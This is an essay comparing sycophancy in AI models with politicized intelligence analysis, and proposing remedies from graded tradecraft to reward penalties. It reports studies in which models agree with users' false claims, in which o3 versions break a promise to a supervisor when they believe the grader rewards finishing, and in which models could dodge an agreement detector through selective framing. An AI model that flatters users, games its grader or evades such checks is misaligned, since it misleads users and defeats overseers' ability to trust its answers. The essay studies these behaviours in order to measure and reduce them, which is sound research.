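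Even a weak preference for agreement can have large effects under the formula. The result depends on whether the reward model learns when agreement is justified. If it does, training will strengthen agreement mainly with people who are right, but if it learns only that people tend to choose responses that agree, training will strengthen agreement with everyone. The Meta researchers acknowledge that justified agreement in the data could teach a model to favor agreement in general. They examined people's choices without training any models on them, so we can't tell from their study which pattern a model would learn.

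These results make the general claim that ratings cause sycophancy much less convincing. They also suggest that who gives the ratings and what they are asked to judge matter a lot.

### Causes other than human approval

Developers increasingly use AI models instead of people as judges, and these models can introduce their own bias toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model with instructions emphasizing each value and, separately, with instructions emphasizing its opposite.

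For all 20 values, the first kind of training led to more unjustified agreement. The average increase was only about 3 percentage points, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce a difference. With 20 random values, the effects went in both directions. The experiment shows how a well-meant instruction can cause sycophancy, but not how often this happens. Agency managers who told evaluators to reward "responsiveness" could run into the same problem without asking a policymaker for a rating.

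Information about the user can also cause sycophancy after training. The same researchers gave 14 models a paragraph describing the user just before the user's message. Unjustified agreement rose in every model, by about 7 percentage points on average. Describing a different person had little effect. This resembles an analyst who studies the "personalities of consumers", except that nobody was rating the models at the time.

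A more basic objection is that some of this behavior may be reasonable deference rather than an attempt to please. People often know things, so a sensible listener gives some weight to what they say, as the honest analyst did in the earlier missile example. To separate this deference from flattery in AI models, *BASIL* (2025) compares how far a model shifts when the user holds a belief with how far it shifts when a third party holds it. The comparison is imperfect because a user who mentions someone else's opinion may be hinting at agreement with it.

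Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a broader version of this test on four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For each question, they presented the same wrong answer but varied who supported it. The models followed apparently credible sources, such as experts and reference works, far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a source that seemed more trustworthy backed different wrong answers, the models chose the source's answer more often.

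The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. In both versions, the score depended only on accuracy. The user's false claim influenced the models' answers about as much in each. If the models were agreeing to win the user's approval, we would expect them to agree less when the user couldn't see the answer.

This is strong evidence that much factual sycophancy comes from giving a user's unsupported claim too much weight. Human ratings could still be a cause, because training on them could have taught the models to give users' claims that weight. A model could keep a habit learned from approval even when no approval is available, and nothing in the RLHF formula requires the habit to depend on who is watching. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party,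 so part of the effect does seem specific to users. Questions with a correct answer are also a poor test of flattery or of taking someone's side in a quarrel.

The results also show that a model can resist users without having good judgment. In a set of questions where the suggested answer was sometimes right, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. But Opus also adopted a credible source's answer only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet. Measuring only deference to users would make Opus look much better and could hide that it was also less responsive to credible sources.

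Cheng and Reshidi's checking model offers another explanation. If users are suspicious enough of surprising answers, the incentive to flatter would remain even if developers removed every reward for agreement. This explanation is theoretical. Cheng and Reshidi haven't measured how users check answers or shown that any company trains its models this way.

Their model predicts that sycophancy varies by topic, and it does. Celebi and colleagues reported that users' wrong claims prevailed 94 percent of the time in international law but 43 percent of the time in elementary mathematics. But the other explanations predict similar variation. A model that is less sure of its answer should give more weight to what a user says, and under the RLHF formula it can shift further toward agreement. Differences between topics therefore don't establish which explanation is right, and all of them could be partly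 true.

### Pleasing the grader instead of the user

The judge that scores a model can reward something other than what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied what a model does when this happens. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a long period of reinforcement learning that focused on abilities and included no safety training.

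The researchers made two copies of each version. They trained the first on invented documents in which the automated grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second on documents in which those preferences are swapped. They gave both copies a task that required breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model follows only its developers' wishes, the first copy shouldn't break more promises than the second.

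| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so by the later stage the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The researchers found a similar trend when they averaged results on coding style across 14 tests, though its strength varied by test. OpenAI's released models do get safety training, so these percentages don't describe how they behave.

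This supports a more general version of the worry, that training by any judge can teach a model to give that judge what it rewards. It isn't evidence that human approval causes flattery, because the grader was an automated program and the model wasn't agreeing with a user. If the grader rewards correcting the user, the same model might correct users very reliably. In one example the researchers chose for illustration, a model reasoned that it should follow the users' preferences because graders would reward that.

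By Hibbits's account, analysts in the CIA's Soviet office similarly learned what the front office would approve. That approval differs from a policymaker's satisfaction, so an agency that stopped counting readers' ratings would still have to worry about what its own evaluators rewarded.

### How far the comparison with analysts goes

Analysts and AI models face similar judges but respond to them in quite different ways.

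| | Intelligence analyst | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the work | Mainly the reader and the analyst's managers | Paid raters, users, and automated graders |
| Whether the judge can check it | Seldom, for a forecast | Often for mathematics or code, less often for advice |
| How a judgment has an effect | Through praise, access, promotion and the analyst's own choices | Developers use it to change the model directly |
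| What limits the pull toward agreement | Professional norms, colleagues and other readers | Other sources of reward and the restraint on training |
| What happens when readers disagree | They often receive the same report | Each can get a different answer |

The most important similarity is that the judge often can't tell whether the answer is right. A person comparing two explanations of an unfamiliar subject has to rely on how convincing each one seems and how well it fits what they already believe, and so does an official rating a forecast. This is less of a problem in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can often show whether an answer is right, but few intelligence questions can be checked so quickly.

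Ratings affect an AI model's behavior much more strongly than an analyst's. An analyst would need about 270 comparisons to clearly distinguish a preference of 56 percent to 44 from chance. Few analysts get that much feedback in years, because readers seldom return the forms. A developer can collect thousands of comparisons and use all of them to adjust one model. The jump from 50 percent agreement to 92 percent in the illustration therefore does not show how far an agency's surveys would shift its analysts.

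Analysts need fewer ratings than a model to learn what an official wants, since a speech may be enough. They also have career motives that a model lacks, including fear of dismissal. But professional norms give them a reason to tell the truth even when it earns a bad rating. Developers can try to train similar standards into a model, but training that rewards something else can weaken them, as OpenAI thinks its 2025 update did.

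Having several readers protects analysts from sycophancy better than it protects AI models. A chatbot's users disagree with one another, as Kerr said policymakers do, but the chatbot answers each of them separately. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, two people ask about intermittent fasting, and the chatbot tells the hopeful one that the evidence is encouraging and the skeptic that the case looks weak. An intelligence agency is closest to the chatbot's position when it prepares a briefing for one official, which is also when having other readers protects it least.

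In one respect, policymakers' satisfaction ratings may be worse than the data developers usually collect for RLHF. Policymakers rate reports on policies they may have helped to make, whereas paid raters often judge answers to other people's questions and so have less reason to defend the user's mistake. The closest equivalent in AI to policymakers' ratings is feedback from the thumbs-up button, which OpenAI added to its training shortly before it had to withdraw the resulting update.

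The AI evidence therefore makes it more plausible that officials' ratings favor agreement in some cases, but it doesn't show how much. It also shows that an average can hide a stronger preference in particular cases. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was under 9 points overall but more than 23 points on invalid moral and personal claims. An agency could find almost no overall preference for agreement in its ratings and still have a serious problem with the few reports that contradict a policy.

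The experiments on updating are also a reason to be careful about accusing analysts of sycophancy. An analyst whose draft moves toward an official's view after a meeting may have learned something from the official, who sometimes has private information from foreign leaders. Researchers can test a model by replacing the official with an equally well-informed stranger and checking whether the answer moves as far. For an analyst, the best available evidence is whether the final paper gives a reason for the change that would persuade someone who had never met the official.

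## How can agencies and AI developers use feedback without rewarding agreement?

Agencies and AI developers still need to listen to readers, who know things about their own needs that nobody else does, but they can try to stop rewarding agreement. Many existing protections deal with obvious distortion after somebody complains but leave the ordinary rewards unchanged. Those rewards can distort analysis even when nobody orders it. Mark Lowenthal's list of types of politicization, as War on the Rocks summarizes it, includes analysts who alter later reports after "repeated, negative reactions" to earlier ones.

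### Pledges, laws and ombudsmen

When Robert Gates answered his accusers before the Senate committee on 3 October 1991, he denied ever slanting intelligence but conceded that the perception of it was real. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Nomination of Robert M. Gates* (1992) records eight measures he offered in response. Within the CIA, Gates would tell all analysts that he wanted open disagreement, have the inspector general monitor the analytic process, add the subject to training courses and ask analysts for their own ideas. Outside the agency, he encouraged Congress to revive its subcommittees on analysis, planned to ask the president's intelligence advisory board for help, and would consider a council of retired officers to hear complaints.

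The remaining measure came closest to changing what the agency rewarded. Gates thought managers' performance evaluations should cover how open they were to alternative views and whether they defended their analysts' work after approving it. A manager who kept sending back unwelcome drafts would then risk a worse evaluation. But the manager's boss would presumably write the evaluation, and might not want those drafts either. Surveying the manager's analysts anonymously would be a better check.

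The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence backed Gates's nomination as director by 11 votes to 4. In March 1992, he told staff in the CIA auditorium that even the perception of a tainted search for truth "deeply troubles us" (Gates, 1992, *Guarding Against Politicization*). A speech like this can make it easier for analysts to object, but they will probably watch more closely who gets promoted afterward.

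Congress wrote a requirement of political independence into law in 1992 and strengthened it in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate on Iraq. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) explains that the 2004 act also led to ICD 203 and to an ombudsman for analytic integrity. An analyst can now cite the law when refusing an improper order. The law helps much less when an analyst softens a draft before anyone has asked, because there is no order to refuse.

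An ombudsman can investigate only what people are willing to report, and reporting can take courage. Barry Zulauf had a signed resignation letter ready when he told John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, what the inquiry into the 2020 election reporting had found. Ratcliffe let the report go to Congress unchanged, but few junior analysts could risk their jobs this way. All these protections were also in place when, according to an article quoted by Outside the Beltway, more CIA employees began to worry about political influence on analysis after President Trump returned to office.

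Reviewing a particular paper can reveal pressure that a search for orders would miss. In 1985 the CIA sent policymakers a paper arguing that the Soviet Union was behind the 1981 attempt to kill Pope John Paul II. Gates then asked one office to write an attack on the paper and a panel to examine how the agency had handled the question. He told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the panel found no instructions from the agency's leaders, but found that people lower down had been influenced by what they thought the leaders wanted to hear. Both reviews came after policymakers had received the paper. An agency could instead commission the attack first and send it with the paper.

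### Grading the reasoning

ICD 203 requires analysis to be relevant to customers and independent of political considerations. Relevance is one of the directive's nine tradecraft standards, and a group in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) grades a random sample of products on each of them every year. Independence is one of five broader standards and doesn't get its own score, although a slanted paper should lose points for ignoring alternatives or overstating its confidence.

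In the procedure Riehle describes, two graders separately score a product on each standard from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), then discuss their scores to reach a consensus. A third grader reviews the result. The graders leave out the standard on accuracy because it is too hard to judge at that stage. Policymakers take no part in the process, so a product earns no points for agreeing with them.

This only helps if the scores depend more on the report than on who grades it. Marcoci and colleagues ran what they describe as the first empirical test of this, using a slightly simplified version of ODNI's scale. They had 41 postgraduate students grade 27 reports on invented reasoning problems, with three students grading each report. The students' agreement was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean that the scores have almost no consistent relationship to the reports.

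A second group of 36 students first practiced by grading a sample report together in twos and threes. They then separately graded the 13 original reports that had caused the most disagreement. Agreement rose to 0.61 on the ten reports that had three graders. The average gap between two graders of the same report fell from 5.4 to 4.1 points, out of a possible 24.

Training probably helps, but the experiment can't show how much. With so few reports, the margin of error for the trained group runs from below zero to 0.89. Students who had practiced together also later graded the same report, so they may have learned one another's habits as well as the scale. ODNI's graders have far more experience than these students, and nobody has published a similar test of them.

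Tim van Gelder, who worked on the same research project, reports that a later study found poor agreement when one person used the scale but reasonable agreement when the researchers combined three independent ratings. This is mildly encouraging for ODNI, which also uses three people, though they don't rate independently. Van Gelder also worries that a tired or bored grader may grade mechanically, for example by rewarding a paper for having many caveats without asking whether they are the right ones. Adding up the scores is another problem, because a paper with terrible logic and top marks for everything else would get 21 points out of 24.

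The Defense Intelligence Agency has a similar system, in which analysts grade papers from other divisions. According to Riehle, the agency reports only combined scores, which it uses to decide what training analysts need. That is fair to individuals, but it means an analyst gets no personal credit for a well-argued paper that annoys an official, while the official's complaint about that specific paper may well reach the analyst's manager. Agencies could correct this by letting promotion panels see an analyst's average score over many papers. But analysts might then start writing to please the graders, who can also reward the wrong things.

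Independent graders also need protection from the people they grade. Marchio, in *Review of National Intelligence*, describes an earlier effort in the 1970s, when a small staff under the Director of Central Intelligence reviewed the agencies' finished products. One review classed more than half of 99 short reports from a single month as "marginal" or "filler", and found titles that the text didn't support. The staff's deputy chief wrote that they were "about as welcome in some quarters as tax collectors". The reviews lasted 20 months. The present system is harder to abolish because Congress required it by law and gets a yearly report on it.

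### Checking judgments against events

Good tradecraft scores don't show that analysts were right. When Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee checked its own record in 1951, it also looked for the causes of its errors. All three errors it counted concerned China. The reviewers blamed a shortage of intercepted communications and admitted that "we do not yet understand the mind of the Communist Chinese leaders". A satisfaction survey would hardly have revealed that gap, because the committee's readers presumably didn't understand those leaders either.

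The score is less informative than the diagnosis. With 25 of 36 assessments counted as correct and eight still open, the committee could have been right 69 to 92 percent of the time. Even that range is generous, because the reviewers admitted that they had worded some judgments equivocally. Vague wording makes a judgment harder to mark wrong in an accuracy review, and also less likely to annoy a reader.

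Analysts can avoid this problem by giving a deadline and a probability. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the analyst's real estimate is *p* and the paper says *r*, the analyst should expect a score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *r*)².

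The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and analysts get their best expected score by writing their honest estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks a friendly government has a 30 percent chance of falling this year, but writes 10 percent because the official is sure it will survive. Based on the analyst's real estimate, the expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25. Agreeing with the official earns nothing because the official's opinion doesn't enter the formula.

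The penalty is small, though, and luck can easily hide it. Even an evaluator who had both the honest and the shaded versions would need more than 80 separate forecasts like this one before the honest versions scored clearly better. Few analysts make that many checkable forecasts in a year. Accuracy scores are therefore more useful for judging an office or a kind of question than for deciding one analyst's promotion.

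An agency that scores only the forecasts it published gives analysts a reason to avoid hard questions. The British reviewers dealt with this by also noting the crises that the committee had failed to forecast. Any accuracy review should start with a list of important events and check whether anyone warned of them.

### Asking readers what they can judge

No published experiment appears to have tested whether different survey questions would make policymakers' ratings less dependent on agreement. The proposals below are reasonable inferences from general research on ratings.

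Agencies could start by dropping questions that ask whether a report is right. Policymakers can reliably answer questions such as "Which decision did this help with?" and "Did it arrive before you had to make that decision?" Someone who dislikes the conclusion may still call the report irrelevant, but Koehler's experiment with scientists suggests that specific questions reduce the effect of prior beliefs. Agencies can also check the timing answer against a calendar.

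Agencies could also improve feedback by recording what readers believed before reading a report. Suppose readers give reports an average of 4.2 out of 5 when they already agree with the conclusion and 3.4 when they don't, whoever wrote them. If one analyst contradicts readers in 10 percent of reports and another does so in 40 percent, the first will average 4.12 and the second 3.88, so the second looks worse. Knowing readers' prior views, the agency could compare the analysts separately on reports that matched those views and reports that contradicted them, and would find no difference.

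This would remove much of the reward for choosing agreeable conclusions, but it has two serious problems. First, analysts who learn the reader's view before they write could tailor the report to it, so someone else would have to collect the answer and keep it from them until the report was finished. Second, officials may refuse to write down an opinion that could embarrass them later. A briefer could ask for a rough probability on a few important questions each year, which would be easier to get than a form for every report.

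Bias wouldn't explain the whole gap between 4.2 and 3.4, because a well-informed reader can have good reason to doubt a report that contradicts them. The adjustment keeps analysts from being rated lower merely because they disagree with readers more often, but it can't show which disagreements were justified.

Asking readers to rate a report again once the outcome is known would help. An official who called a warning overblown in March might rate it very differently in December. In the earlier example of an analyst choosing between honesty and agreement, honesty earned better ratings only if the reader usually learned the truth before rating, which is much more likely with a later rating. This would work best for questions with clear outcomes. Officials may have left by then, or may wrongly remember having expected what happened, which is another reason to record their views beforehand. Agencies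 would also need to ask about reports that were wrong but welcome, since nobody is likely to bring those up.

### Testing and correcting AI models

AI developers can test for unwanted agreement much more directly, by asking the same question twice and changing only what the model is told about the user or the user's opinion. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a paragraph describing the user, unjustified agreement rose by anywhere from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect was weaker when a long, unrelated technical conversation came between the description and the question. The researchers suggest that developers might leave out or summarize a user's profile when the task calls for factual correction.

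The models also agreed less with users who seemed open to disagreement. Unjustified agreement averaged 34 percent when the user's message showed little openness and 14 percent when it showed a lot. Because the comparison used different messages, something else about them may explain part of the gap. If the effect is real, users can get more honest answers by sounding open to disagreement.

A test like this can reward a model for disagreeing too much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define strongly challenging a valid claim as inappropriate pushback, but their main measure counts only unjustified agreement. They also built their test messages around claims that are false, contested or impossible to verify. A model that contradicted everybody would therefore get a perfect score. Developers need a second set of questions where the user is right, and should report both results.

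The same problem arises when developers try to correct the training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false claim, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. They report that Papadatos and Freedman tested a similar penalty in 2024 and found that it reduced sycophancy when a program chose the highest-scoring of several answers.

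The difficulty is knowing when the user is wrong. Suppose raters give an answer 0.24 for agreeing with the user and only 0.1 for being correct, because they can't easily check whether it is. Suppose also that the model agrees half the time before training, and that *b*, the strength of the restraint in the earlier formula, is 0.1. The table shows how often the model would agree after training.

| Penalty for agreeing | When the user is wrong | When the user is right |
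|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 97% |
| 0.14, only when the user is wrong | 50% | 97% |
| 0.24, always | 27% | 73% |
| 0.5, always | 3% | 17% |

The second row shows the proposed correction with perfect knowledge of who is wrong. It only returns the model to its starting point, so a model that was sycophantic before this stage stays that way. In the third row, the penalty exactly cancels the raters' preference for agreement and leaves only their preference for correctness. The model then gives the right answer 73 percent of the time, whether or not the user is right. In the last row, the developer has overcorrected. If users are right half the time, this model is correct about 57 percent of the time, slightly less often than with no penalty.

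In real training, the developer needs a program to detect agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained to avoid the penalty may exploit the program's mistakes. For instance, it could learn to endorse a false belief through selective framing, without saying "you're right". Analysts get around rules in a similar way when they put an unwelcome judgment on the back page.

Developers can also give less weight to users' immediate ratings, which OpenAI thought had contributed to its failed update in 2025. Small changes in weight could have large effects. Suppose the main reward favors correcting the user by 0.3 and the thumbs-up ratings favor agreement by 0.5. Under the same assumptions as before, the model agrees 27 percent of the time if the ratings count at 40 percent of their full value, and 73 percent of the time if they count at 80 percent. OpenAI's experience doesn't show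 what the right weight is, and a developer that ignored the ratings would lose useful reports of real faults.

### What agencies and developers could borrow from each other

The paired test is the most useful method for agencies to borrow. During training courses, an agency could give analysts the same evidence, then tell a random half that the reader hopes for one answer and the rest that the reader hopes for the other. The agency would need about 170 analysts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference if 50 percent of one group and 65 percent of the other would reach the same conclusion. Analysts may resist pressure more in an exercise than when a real official is waiting, so a small difference wouldn't prove that the agency had no problem, but a large one would be strong evidence that it did.

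Agencies could also have analysts draft their main judgment before hearing what an official thinks, and developers might similarly withhold user profiles while a model drafts its answer. A briefer or manager would find out which decision the official faced and pass on the question. The analyst could revise the judgment afterward if the official had new information, and would record in the file what changed and why. This takes some time, and it works badly when the official's opinion is already in the newspapers.

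Policymakers themselves have the easiest remedy. If a reader's apparent openness affects analysts as much as it seemed to affect AI models, an official could get better reports by asking for the best case against the policy and thanking the person who provides it. The request has to be believable. An official who asks for dissent and then stops inviting the dissenter to meetings teaches everyone that dissent is unwelcome.

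A penalty for agreement would suit AI developers better than agencies. A developer can collect thousands of questions with known answers and penalize agreement only where the user is wrong. An agency usually can't tell which officials are wrong until much later, so it would reward disagreement for its own sake. Officials would soon discount analysts who always objected.

Developers could borrow intelligence agencies' idea of judging the reasoning separately from the reader's reaction. Trained graders who didn't write the question could score how well an answer handles sources, uncertainty and alternatives. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favor agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions. If so, these graders would favor it less than users do. The experiments with ICD 203 suggest using several graders and training them together first. Developers could also ask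 users a month later how the advice turned out. Fewer people would answer than press a thumbs-up button, but some would know by then whether the chatbot was right.
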